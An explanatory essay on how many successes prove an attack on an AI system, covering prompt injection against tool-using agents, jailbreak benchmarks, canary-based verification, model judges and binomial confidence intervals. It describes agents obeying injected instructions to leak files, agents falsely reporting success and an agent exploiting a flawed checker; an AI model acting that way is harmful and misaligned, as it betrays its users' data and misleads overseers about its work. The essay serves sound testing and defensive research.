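# How Many Successes Prove an Attack on an AI System: Evidence Standards When Behaviour Is Probabilistic and State-Dependent

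## What a claim of a successful attack asserts

Penetration testing is the practice of attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses that a real intruder could use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *penetration testing* lists several official definitions, and more than one of them adds that the testers work under constraints. The security control CA-8, reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* page, lists those constraints as time, resources and skills. It states that the test can be used either to validate a vulnerability or to determine how well a system resists adversaries within those limits. IEEE's *Penetration Testing* describes the work as ending in a written record of findings, evidence and recommended repairs.

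The distinction between the two uses rarely matters for ordinary software. An exploit that worked in the morning will usually work in the afternoon, so a tester who has shown that a vulnerability exists has also shown roughly how often it can be exploited. Race conditions, where success depends on timing, are the familiar exception. With AI systems, a single success usually doesn't show how often an attack works, so "the attack succeeded" can mean several different things.

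AI red teaming is the corresponding practice for AI systems, though it is less clearly defined. A 2023 US executive order defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including harmful outputs and unforeseen behaviour. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found this definition strikingly vague. They examined six exercises on early systems such as GPT-4 and Bing Chat. Only three led to published examples of the harmful behaviour, and the organisations had no common standard for what to report.

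*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a shift from describing failures qualitatively to measuring attack success rates, which people use to argue that one system is safer than another or that a repair worked. An attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of trials, for a stated attack, target, starting state and scoring rule. A trial is one complete attempt from that starting state, and a judge (a person, a program or another model) scores it as a success or failure.

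Much of the current worry concerns agents, which are AI models that act through tools such as email, a browser, a shell or a payment system. An agent's authority is what its permissions let it do without a further check. The typical attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker places text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker does not need access to the agent, because the instructions can be in a web page or email that the agent later reads. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) gives the example of a model inside an email client that forwards messages to an inbox the attacker controls. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher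 Warns*).

### The comparison with SQL injection

The name "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on websites. A vulnerable site builds a database query by inserting whatever a visitor types directly into it. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language such queries are written in, the database runs it as part of the query.

Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, written for the security firm NCC Group, explains why testing for prompt injection differs from testing for SQL injection. A database is deterministic. Given the same data and settings, it answers the same injected query the same way each time, so the response shows the tester whether the vulnerability is there. A language model, in most configurations, may answer the same input differently each time. Selvi demonstrates this with a small application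 and an injected input meant to make it answer "Secure" regardless of the truth. On the first attempt it answered "Insecure", and a tester used to SQL injection would have passed the application at that point. After a few repetitions, the identical input produced "Secure".

A larger experiment supports this. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, 50 harmful requests in plain wording, with no attack technique. Their most content-sensitive judge, a model that checks whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is, found no successes in the baseline test. When they drew 100 answers to each request, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. That share is probably somewhat too high, because the judge had 100 chances per request to mistake a failure for a success, and some of the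 outputs were incoherent or off topic. Even so, a single refusal was poor evidence of what the model would produce on the next try.

Part of this variation comes from random sampling. A language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a sampling procedure then picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Testers can lower it to make a run easier to repeat, but NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* points out that a model at temperature zero can still violate its policy or be manipulated. Lowering the temperature may only make these failures more consistent.

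The rest of the variation comes from state, meaning everything besides the attack that affects the outcome, including the conversation so far, stored memory, retrieved data, permissions, settings and model version. Databases also have state, so an injected query may work on one server and fail on another, but a tester who restores a database to its earlier state gets the earlier result again. A language model's output can still vary after its state is restored, because the output is sampled.

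Repeating trials accounts for chance but not for state-dependence. Suppose an attack works in 5 per cent of trials. It may have a 5 per cent chance of success in every state, or it may always work in one state, which arose in one trial out of twenty, and never work in any other. The risk differs between these cases because an attacker who can bring about the vulnerable state would succeed at will. A tester cannot begin to tell the two cases apart without recording the state of each trial.

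### One success in twenty

In a hypothetical test, an email agent can read a company employee's mailbox, open files and send messages. A tester sends the mailbox a message containing an injected instruction to forward a confidential file to an outside address, then gives the agent an ordinary job, such as summarising the morning's email. She runs this trial twenty times, restoring the starting state between trials. The agent forwards the file in one trial and only writes the summary in the other nineteen.

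The tester can now claim that the attack can succeed against the system as tested. One sound trial is enough to support this existence claim. The file must actually have reached the outside address, and the injected message, not a user request or a mistake in the test set-up, must have caused the forwarding. The agent's statement that it sent the file is weak evidence, because models make things up. Selvi mentions models that respond to an attack with a made-up list of their hidden instructions, which an eager tester can mistake for a leak. The tester also needs a record of the model version, permissions and settings, because "the system as tested" has no definite meaning without that record.

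The nineteen failures do not count against the existence claim, and neither would five failed attempts by a developer. Failures are evidence about the attack's success rate, which can be low even when the attack has certainly worked. In a challenge that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, for example, participants broke every model many times but succeeded in only 1.47 per cent of chats with the most robust one.

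A large number of successes may strengthen an existence claim less than the count suggests. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) reports that researchers ran two automated attack tools against the same small model. One tool, PISmith, found 7,132 working attacks and the other, RL-Hammer, found 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection and then tried new attacks on 40 tasks chosen as known weak spots. At worst, attackers hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the version trained on the smaller one in 11. The sample is small, though the pattern held in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute the result at least partly to the tools reusing a trick once it worked, so that thousands of successes were rewordings of a few attacks. Fifty successful variants of one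 message injected into the email agent may likewise be evidence of only one weakness.

"The agent forwards the file about 5 per cent of the time" is a claim about a rate, whereas "one trial in twenty succeeded" only describes what happened on the tester's machine. Chouldechova and colleagues compare moving from the second statement to the first to a clinical trial, where doctors observe survival among enrolled patients but want to draw a conclusion about patients in general. They call this an inferential claim. It holds only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions it covers. Even then, the true rate may be some way from 5 per cent, and statisticians express that uncertainty as a confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with the count. The tester must therefore hold the attack and starting state fixed, or say how they varied. She must also choose the scoring rule and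 the number of trials beforehand, without stopping early when an attack succeeds, and report all the trials, including the unsuccessful ones.

She must also say what she divided by, because many published attack success rates are not successes per trial. In the common formula, which Nguyen and colleagues give, a goal counts as achieved if any permitted attempt achieves it, and the rate is the share of goals achieved. The email test has one goal, forwarding the file, and one of its twenty attempts succeeded, so the rate is 100 per cent by that formula and 5 per cent per trial. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees "attack success rate" without a definition cannot know which one is meant. The first is more relevant to an attacker who can send twenty emails, while the second helps a defender estimate how likely each email is to succeed. How reassuring a low rate per trial is depends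 on exposure, the number of attempts an attacker can make before someone stops them.

Now suppose that the developer changes the agent, the tester repeats her twenty trials, and the agent never forwards the file. The developer wants to announce that the attack no longer works. But the unchanged agent could easily have produced the same result, since it failed to forward the file in nineteen of the twenty trials before the repair. An absence claim, which says that an attack does not work or no longer works, therefore has to state a ceiling on the attack's success rate. To support a low ceiling, the tester needs many more trials than she needed to show that the attack exists.

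She also needs to say which attacks and states the claim covers. NVISO describes a team that tested a chatbot against known ways of extracting its hidden instructions, with coverage that looked fine. Two days after launch, a user extracted the instructions with a variation that was not in the test suite. The tests may have been good evidence about the attacks in the suite, but the team mistakenly treated them as evidence about attacks in general. NIST notes that all such evaluations can underestimate what attackers with more time, resources "or luck" will find, and that they describe a model at only one moment.

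In 2025 the security company Aim found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft tried to fix it in April and discovered further security issues around the same vulnerability in May. Aim withheld its research until Microsoft had fixed the flaw completely.

Here the contrast with SQL injection is sharper than Selvi's point about repetition suggests. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C notes that programmers can stop SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the visitor's text separate from the instructions so that the database never runs it. A claim that such a query resists injection rests on how the query works, so nobody has to count failed attacks. Language models lack this separation. They receive instructions and data as one stream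 of text and predict what comes next, so a claim that a model resists injection has to rest on counting failed attacks, unless a safeguard outside the model blocks the attack's effect. If the email agent has no permission to send anything outside the company, and the mail server enforces this, the file cannot leave by that route, however often an injection succeeds in steering the model.

### From a success to a finding

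A finding is an entry in a test report that asserts a weakness, with evidence and a severity. It combines a statement that something happened with a judgement of how much it matters, and people can accept the statement but reject the judgement. Chouldechova and colleagues would call the judgement an evaluative claim. In their medical comparison, it is the step from "more patients survived" to "this treatment is better", which may also depend on side effects and cost.

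Disputes between researchers and vendors are often about this second part, even when they sound like arguments about the first. Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), a Japanese account of reporting by the security site BleepingComputer, describes a researcher who reported several Copilot behaviours to Microsoft, including a way to upload file types that the product normally blocks. Microsoft ruled the reports out of scope. Its reasons for such rulings include that an attack crosses no security boundary, that its effects stay within the reporter's own environment, or that it yields only low-privilege information. On this account nobody denied that the upload went through, so more trials would not have settled the dispute. BleepingComputer attributed the disagreement to definitions, since researchers call any real risk a vulnerability and Microsoft reserves the word for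 a breached boundary. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records a similar case that more trials would not have settled either. The vendor held that the problem was not a security issue because an existing feature, Workspace Trust, should mitigate it.

The confusion also runs in the other direction. A developer who dismisses the email agent's failure because "it only happens one time in twenty" sounds as if they are disputing the evidence, but they are talking about importance. So is a reviewer who accepts an attack only if it succeeds in, say, half of repeated trials, a rule known as a reproduction threshold. Such a rule may be a sensible way to decide which reports deserve attention, since staff time is short and false reports are common, but the file has left the company even if the attack falls below the threshold. How bad that is depends on what the agent had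 the authority to do. David C suggests judging an injection's impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools, which in this case means an outsider could freely use an employee's mailbox.

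## How to establish that a single run succeeded

The email agent's result of one success in twenty trials is accurate only if the file reached the outside address in that one trial and stayed inside the company in the other nineteen. A scoring error in either direction distorts the attack success rate, and running more trials does not remove it. This is one reason Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing such rates requires valid measurement.

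Scoring a run requires a success condition, and existing tests define success differently. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that turns ordinary agent benchmarks into injection tests, counts a success when the agent requests the harmful tool call with the required details, even if the call then fails. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark from 2024, counts one only when the environment has changed exactly as the attacker intended, according to *AgentArmor* (2025). In *LivePI* (2026), the judge decides separately whether the agent took steps towards the attacker's goal and whether the attacker achieved it. If the email agent tried to send the file and the mail server blocked it, the trial would succeed under MetaPI's rule and fail under AgentDojo's. Both rules are reasonable because they measure different things, namely whether an attacker can steer the model and whether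 harm followed, but testers have to report which one they used.

The condition must also describe something the attacker had no right to cause. Wang and colleagues point out that a supplier may raise the amount on its own invoice. An agent that pays the new amount has done its job, but if an unrelated email causes the same change, that is an attack. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) handles this by requiring the user's request to settle the disputed decision or name the record that does. In one case, the request makes the platform's order record the basis for a refund, and the record authorises $899.99 while the buyer's text claims $1,074.99. Two annotators reviewed 111 draft cases and agreed on whether a case met this requirement only 84.7 per cent of the time. The researchers revised or discarded the doubtful cases and kept 90.

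### The agent's own account

An agent's statement that an attack worked is weak evidence, even when the agent has run real commands to check. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat security conference, Dolan-Gavitt gave an example from XBOW, a company that builds AI agents to find weaknesses in other people's software. One agent seemed to have read a server's password file, but because of a quoting mistake in its command, it had read the one on its own machine. A tester has the same reason to distrust the email agent's account, even though the email agent is a target and XBOW's agents are attackers.

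A normal-looking result is also poor evidence that an attack failed. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long software jobs with injected instructions hidden in files and program output. GPT-5 often treated these instructions as part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's. It completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs, although about a quarter of the attacks on it succeeded. A user who received the work they had asked for might well not have noticed the attack.

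### How a planted secret verifies a run

XBOW's solution was to make the agent supply evidence that ordinary, non-AI code could check. The simplest such evidence is a planted secret, which security testers call a canary or a flag. The tester puts a long random string somewhere the agent should not be able to reach, such as a file on the server, a database record or another user's private profile. To claim success, the agent must hand over the string, which a short program compares with the original. Nobody can realistically guess the string, so a match shows that protected information got out, and nobody has to interpret the agent's account of how.

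The email test can work the same way. Before each trial, the tester writes a new random string into the confidential file. Afterwards, a program searches for that string in the outside mailbox, which she controls. She changes the string every time because an agent with memory might otherwise send one it had seen in an earlier trial. The string must also appear nowhere else in the test, or a match will not show that it came from the file. A simple search will miss a string that the agent has encoded or altered, so the absence of a match is weaker evidence than a match.

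Planted secrets mainly suit breaches of confidentiality, so checks for other attacks have to look for a different effect. When an XBOW agent claimed to control a database, the company asked it for two web requests, one that should delay the database by one second and one by five, then sent both and timed the responses itself. For an agent that can make payments, a tester could compare the ledger before and after the run.

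These checks fail when something other than a real weakness can satisfy them. Dolan-Gavitt describes three occasions when an agent found such a shortcut. In one, the checker opened a web address and took a pop-up message as evidence that the agent could run its own code on the target site. XBOW had forgotten to check the type of address, and the agent supplied one that produced the pop-up without involving the target site.

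A matched secret also doesn't show that anything was wrong with the system. Agents can collect secrets by logging in with default administrator passwords, so XBOW advises changing those before a test. Some home storage products deliberately let users read every file on the server. The talk's slides count such intended behaviour as "a certain kind" of false positive, despite the promise of zero false positives in its title.

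Environment checks can also be too strict. In AgentDojo, if the attacker wants all unread emails forwarded, the attack counts as a failure when a single email is missing or the agent misspells the address. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that four of the five benchmarks it examined rely mainly on fixed checks like this, which miss many attacks that succeeded in substance.

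Nguyen, Guo and colleagues scored every run twice, once by checking the environment and once with a judge model that read the log. Averaged over the models tested, the attack success rate was 15.4 per cent by the first method and 19.6 per cent by the second. That gap understates how often the methods disagreed, because 3,367 runs were scored as successes only by the judge model and 1,022 only by the environment check. The researchers read 50 of the disagreements. When only the judge model found a success, the agent had usually begun to follow the injected instruction without finishing. When only the environment check did, the agent had usually done something it would have done anyway, such as writing a file, that happened to match the pattern for an attack.

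### When someone has to read the output

A program cannot detect some outcomes by matching. An agent may leak a confidential plan in its own words, and a chatbot's harmful answer consists only of text. In these cases, a person or another model has to read the output and decide whether the attack succeeded.

People can judge fairly consistently whether a run succeeded. Three annotators labelled runs from INFUSE with an agreement score of 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But reading runs is slow, and a label's meaning depends on the labelling criteria. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers counted a chatbot's answer as harmful if it complied with a harmful request, even if the instructions in the answer would not have worked. Those labels are good evidence that the model complied, but much weaker evidence that the answer was usable.

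Model judges are faster but less dependable. On the human-labelled runs from INFUSE, the main judge, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24 of the 60 attacks that people scored as successful. On a second pass over 388 runs, it repeated its earlier verdict only 90.2 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three models from different companies recognised about 95 per cent of the successes. The human-labelled sample deliberately included many disputed runs, so these figures probably overstate how often the single judge errs in general.

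*A Coin Flip for Safety* found the opposite error, in which judges flag harmless answers as harmful. People re-read 6,642 chatbot answers that an automated judge had flagged as harmful, and found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five of the alarms were false. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round.) Four other judges then scored a selection balanced between harmful and harmless answers, and many did little better than chance. They might do better on ordinary output, because the selection left out all the plain refusals that the first judge had correctly passed over. But when an attack draws many answers to each request, false alarms can build up, as in the Llama 2 experiment. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

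The judges in that study were sometimes nearly unanimous and still wrong, whereas the three-model vote in INFUSE worked well. This may be because the INFUSE judges had a more definite question to answer. They had a log of the agent's actions and had to decide whether an injected instruction had influenced those actions, rather than whether an answer was harmful.

Zhang and colleagues use code to check amounts, recipients and other exact values in the log of tool calls. A model judges the outcome only when it is free text, and then it answers one yes-or-no question about the relevant field, which the code has extracted. People who reviewed a sample of runs agreed with 97.2 per cent of the resulting scores. For the email agent, a program could check whether a message went to the outside address and extract its text, and a model would decide only whether the text disclosed the contents of the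 file.

### How far the choice of judge moves the result

Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, measured the effect of changing only the judge. They used Garak, an open-source scanner that sends a model large numbers of prepared attacks and reports a success rate for each category. About four-fifths of its built-in judges apply simple rules, such as searching for phrases typical of a refusal. The researchers ran 25 categories of attack against three models (Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini), three times each at temperature zero, and collected about 23,000 responses. They scored the same responses with Garak's own judges and with another model, Grok-4.1.

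The two sets of scores differed on more than 5 per cent of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six. In the Misleading category, they differed on 97 per cent. Garak's result for that category depended almost entirely on the judge, so someone reading the report would have learned almost nothing about the model under test.

To find out which judge was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, score the responses in the 22 disputed categories. Garak's judges agreed with it 72 per cent of the time and Grok-4.1 89 per cent. The researchers also tried GPT-4o and Phi-4 as judges, which agreed with GPT-5.2 85 and 82 per cent of the time. A majority vote of the three model judges did slightly worse than Grok-4.1 alone. Garak's judges were more accurate in four categories, so replacing every rule with a model would have made some results worse.

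The paper reports that success rates could vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the judge. This figure is closer to a bound than to an observed shift, because the researchers took the share of responses on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed in each category and applied it above and below the measured rate, although disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The accuracy figures should also be read with caution, because the reference was itself a model. The paper's first author labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93 per cent, but model judges can share mistakes, which would make Grok-4.1 look more accurate relative to Garak's rules. The study also covers only one scanner. Its central result still holds, because measuring how often judges disagree on identical responses doesn't require knowing which of them was right.

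### Why rare successes produce mostly false alarms

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how far to trust a reported success. Dolan-Gavitt illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, 100 have the disease and the test detects 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999, so only about 1 per cent of those who test positive are ill.

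A judge's sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects. Suppose an attack works in 1 per cent of trials and the judge has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent. In 10,000 trials there are 100 real successes, of which the judge recognises 90. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 failures as successes, so fewer than a third of the 288 reported successes are real.

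If the tester knows both numbers, she can correct the rate. The observed rate is made up of real successes that the judge recognised and failures that it wrongly flagged:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for model judges:

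true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 3 reported successes in 100 trials and the same judge, the numerator is 0.03 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.01 and the denominator is 0.90 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.88. The estimated true rate is about 1.1 per cent, a little over a third of the reported rate. With this judge, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below about 17 per cent and too low when it is above that.

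However, a small change in the judge's specificity changes the corrected figure substantially. At 97 per cent specificity the estimate would be zero, and at 99 per cent it would be 2.2 per cent. Testers have to estimate specificity and sensitivity from a calibration set, a collection of runs that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the calibration set held 100 real successes and 100 real failures, the 95 per cent interval for the example would run from 0 to about 8 per cent, so three reported successes from this judge would be compatible with an attack that never works.

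The formula also doesn't show which of the three flagged trials, if any, were real successes. A tester making an existence claim should check all three against the environment or read them herself. For a rate claim, she should also check a random sample of the unflagged trials, because any successes the judge missed will be among those.

A calibration set may not carry over from one system to another. Lee and colleagues show that it can when the judge's errors depend only on whether the output was really a success. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested that assumption by comparing two models on biology exam questions. For one judge, the formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. A value near zero means the judge hardly distinguishes right from wrong, and dividing by it greatly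 magnifies any error. Sharing one calibration between the two models produced a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. A developer who calibrates a judge on an agent before a repair and reuses the figures afterwards runs the same risk, particularly if the repair changes how the agent words its replies.

### The same task without the attack

Even a perfect judge establishes only that the harmful outcome occurred. To attribute it to the attack, the tester needs a benign control, which is the same task run from the same starting state without the attack.

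Suppose the email agent leaks confidential material in 4 of 50 runs with the injected message and in 3 of 50 ordinary runs. The agent has a fault, since it leaks in about one run in fourteen overall, but there is no evidence that the injected message caused any of the leaks. If the message made no difference, four or more of the seven leaks would still occur in the runs with the message half the time by chance. The message might still have a small effect that so few runs would not reliably detect. The tester should report the leak as a weakness without calling it a successful injection. The leak may be a more urgent problem than an injection, because it needs no attacker and a filter that removes injected instructions would not stop it.

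The toolkit from Wang and colleagues discards any attack whose success condition already holds in the benign run. One benign run will catch a condition that is always true, but it will usually miss one that the agent meets in 6 per cent of runs without being attacked. To catch that, a tester has to repeat the benign run about as often as the attack.

Controls also help in interpreting failures. Zhang and colleagues run every task without an injection to confirm that an agent can complete it, since an attack can't make an agent forward a file from a mailbox it can't open. The INFUSE results show why this is needed. The model judge gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 an attack success rate of only 3.2 per cent, but Nguyen, Guo and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness because a spending limit had cut the runs short. A trial that stops early for such a reason should be recorded as incomplete,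 and the number of incomplete trials should be reported alongside the successes and failures.

### What one run must leave behind

A reviewer who was not present can check a claimed success only from its records. INFUSE saves a log of everything the agent did and saw, including what it read, wrote or executed, and checks the final state of the environment before shutting it down. Adding what the other checks require, one run should leave:

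- the attack exactly as the tester delivered it, where she placed it, and whether the agent read it;
- the user's task and every part of the starting state, from the model version to stored memory;
- the limits on steps, spending and network access, and whether the run reached any of them;
- every tool call in order, with its details and result, and the agent's final reply;
- the effect itself, such as the message in the outside mailbox, with the planted secret and the place where it turned up;
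- the success condition as written before the run, the judge's version and instructions, its original verdict, and any later correction by a person;
- the matching control runs, in the same detail.

A tester who keeps a full log can rescore old runs if she finds a fault in her judge. Otherwise she would have to repeat the runs, which might not be possible if the model has changed. Erez and colleagues could compare judges only because each one scored the same saved responses, and they could not have done so if the test had recorded only successes and failures.

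## What a given number of successes proves

One verified success proves that an attack can work in the state in which the tester ran the trial. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming, as a kind of "existence proof", from their criticism of attack success rates because it involves no measurement.

A single success shows that an attack can work, however many trials it took, but it is weak evidence about how often the attack works. If the success came in a single trial, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is 2.5 to 100 per cent. For one success in 20 trials, the interval is 0.13 to 24.9 per cent, and for one in 1,000 it is 0.0025 to 0.56 per cent.

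### How a count becomes a range of rates

These ranges come from the binomial model, which treats trials like tosses of a biased coin. Every trial has the same probability of success, p, and no trial affects another. Restoring the starting state between trials helps to make these assumptions reasonable. The chance of exactly k successes in n trials is then

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials succeed. For one success in 20 trials there are 20 ways. If the email attack's true rate is 5 per cent, the chance of exactly one success is 20 × 0.05 × 0.95^19, or about 38 per cent. The chance is 17 per cent if the true rate is 1 per cent, and 6 per cent if the true rate is 20 per cent, so the tester's result doesn't rule out either. At a true rate of 30 per cent it drops to 0.7 per cent.

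The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, turns this reasoning into two limits. The lower limit is the rate at which one or more successes in 20 trials would have a chance of only 2.5 per cent. The upper limit is the rate at which one success or none would have that chance:

lower limit: 1 − (1 − p)^20 = 0.025, so p = 0.13 per cent

upper limit: (1 − p)^20 + 20p(1 − p)^19 = 0.025, so p = 24.9 per cent

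The "95 per cent" describes the method. If many testers ran such tests and calculated their intervals this way, at least 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread the figure as the probability that the true rate lies in this particular interval.

If the attack had worked in 15 trials out of 20, the interval would run from 50.9 to 91.3 per cent. The tester could claim, just barely, that the attack works more often than not, but not that it works three times in four or that it beats another attack that worked in 10 trials out of 20. If the two attacks had the same true rate, a gap at least that large would appear about 19 per cent of the time.

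The interval's width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes about four times as many. Ten successes in 200 trials give a range of about 2.4 to 9.0 per cent, and 50 in 1,000 give 3.7 to 6.5 per cent.

Many published tests are too small for the comparisons that people draw from them. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that the usual test sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that some researchers use as few as 40. They calculate that even with 75 successes on 150 requests, the confidence interval for the success rate is 41.7 to 58.3 per cent. They also report that key results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would be inconclusive on public test sets alone. The real uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals, since a model's answers vary and real attackers' requests may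 not resemble those in the test.

### Why the usual error bars fail

Many researchers calculate error bars with a simpler method, the normal approximation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended it at a time when evaluations rarely came with any measure of uncertainty. The method relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Its 95 per cent interval is

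observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of trials)

For one success in 20 trials, this formula gives an interval of −4.6 to 14.6 per cent. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper limit is about ten points below the exact one. With 20 trials, the lower limit is negative for any count from one to three successes. If all 20 trials succeed, the formula gives 100 per cent with no uncertainty, whereas the exact interval runs from 83.2 to 100 per cent. If none succeed, it gives 0 per cent, also with no uncertainty.

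Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in results from a real benchmark with 20 questions. They also simulated 80,000 sets of test results, each with 3 to 100 trials and a known true rate. At 100 trials, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95 per cent of the time did so only 92.5 per cent of the time, and they did so less often in smaller tests.

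That average understates the problem for rare attacks, because the simulation drew its true rates evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. For an attack with a true rate of 5 per cent and 20 trials, the supposed 95 per cent interval contains the true rate only about 64 per cent of the time under the binomial model. Most of the misses occur when all 20 trials fail, which happens more than a third of the time, because the formula then gives an interval of zero width at zero.

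Bowyer and colleagues prefer to use either the Wilson interval, an improved approximation from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely as the replacement, because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. For one success in 20 trials, the Wilson interval runs from 0.9 to 23.6 per cent, so the choice hardly changes the conclusion. The exact interval is still safer for a finding that a developer may contest. In the 5 per cent example, it contains the true rate 98 per cent of the time, while the Wilson interval does so about 92 per cent of the time, a little short of its stated confidence.

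### Reproduction thresholds as decision rules

A reproduction threshold gives reviewers a fixed rule for accepting or rejecting a reported attack. For any threshold, reviewers can use the binomial model to calculate how often they will accept an attack with a given true success rate. If a programme requires at least three successes in five trials, an attack with a true rate of 30 per cent has a 13.2 per cent chance of exactly three successes, a 2.8 per cent chance of four and a 0.2 per cent chance of five. The programme will therefore accept it about 16 per cent of the time.

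| Rule | True rate 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 23% | 41% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 16% | 50% | 94% |
| 5 of 5 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 3% | 33% |
| At least 12 of 20 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 25% | 99% |

A rare attack almost never passes the three-of-five rule. If the email attack's true success rate is 5 per cent, it would pass about once in 860 reviews. The result is also arbitrary for attacks in the middle of the range, since one that works half the time has an even chance of rejection. Requiring the same share of successes from 20 trials separates frequent attacks from infrequent ones more reliably, but makes a rare attack even less likely to pass.

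Passing the threshold proves little about how often an attack works. Three successes in five trials give an exact interval of 14.7 to 94.7 per cent for the success rate, so an accepted attack may well work less than half the time. A rejected attack may also work more than half the time, since one success in five gives an interval of 0.5 to 71.6 per cent.

Thresholds are more useful against false alarms. If a judge wrongly marks 1 per cent of failures as successes, independently each time, an attack that never works would pass the three-of-five rule about once in 100,000 reviews. When a tester can check a success against the environment, for instance by finding the planted string, a single success gives strong protection against false alarms, and the tester doesn't have to discard attacks that rarely succeed. Repetition is more valuable when no such check exists, as with many harmful text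 answers. Even then, it doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

The acceptance rates also assume that each attack is reviewed only once. An attack with a true rate of 30 per cent has a 59 per cent chance of passing the three-of-five rule at least once if it is submitted five times. A reviewer could set a defensible rule by choosing the lowest rate worth catching and calculating the number of trials from it. For example, requiring at least one verified success in 59 trials would accept an attack with a true rate of 5 per cent at least 95 per cent of the time.

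### Requiring success every time

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, propose a stricter rule for measuring attack success rates, under which a fixed attack prompt counts as successful only if all k evaluations of it return a harmful verdict. If each evaluation independently has probability p of a harmful verdict, the prompt meets the rule with probability p^k. A prompt with a p of 80 per cent would meet it 33 per cent of the time with five evaluations and 11 per cent of the time with ten. Even when all ten evaluations return a harmful verdict, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for p runs from 69.2 to 100 per cent.

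The researchers tested the rule on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Using ten evaluations instead of one lowered the measured success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. One attack method's rate fell from 96 to 80 per cent. The ranking of the attack methods stayed the same.

The researchers conclude that the judge's randomness caused the entire decline. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same response the same verdict, the measured rates did not fall at all between one evaluation and ten. With ten evaluations, one method's rate was 86 per cent with the judge at temperature zero and 32 per cent at temperature one. The experiment is therefore evidence of how often a judge contradicts itself, but it does not establish how often a target model stops complying when a prompt is repeated.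 The size of the figures is also uncertain, because the paper describes its test set as 10 prompts in one place and 1,000 in another.

Requiring unanimous verdicts from an inconsistent judge can exclude many real successes. Suppose the judge from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, makes independent errors. Requiring ten matching verdicts would confirm only 35 per cent of real successes. Requiring two would confirm 81 per cent, and would already be enough to reduce false alarms to one in every 2,500 failed attempts.

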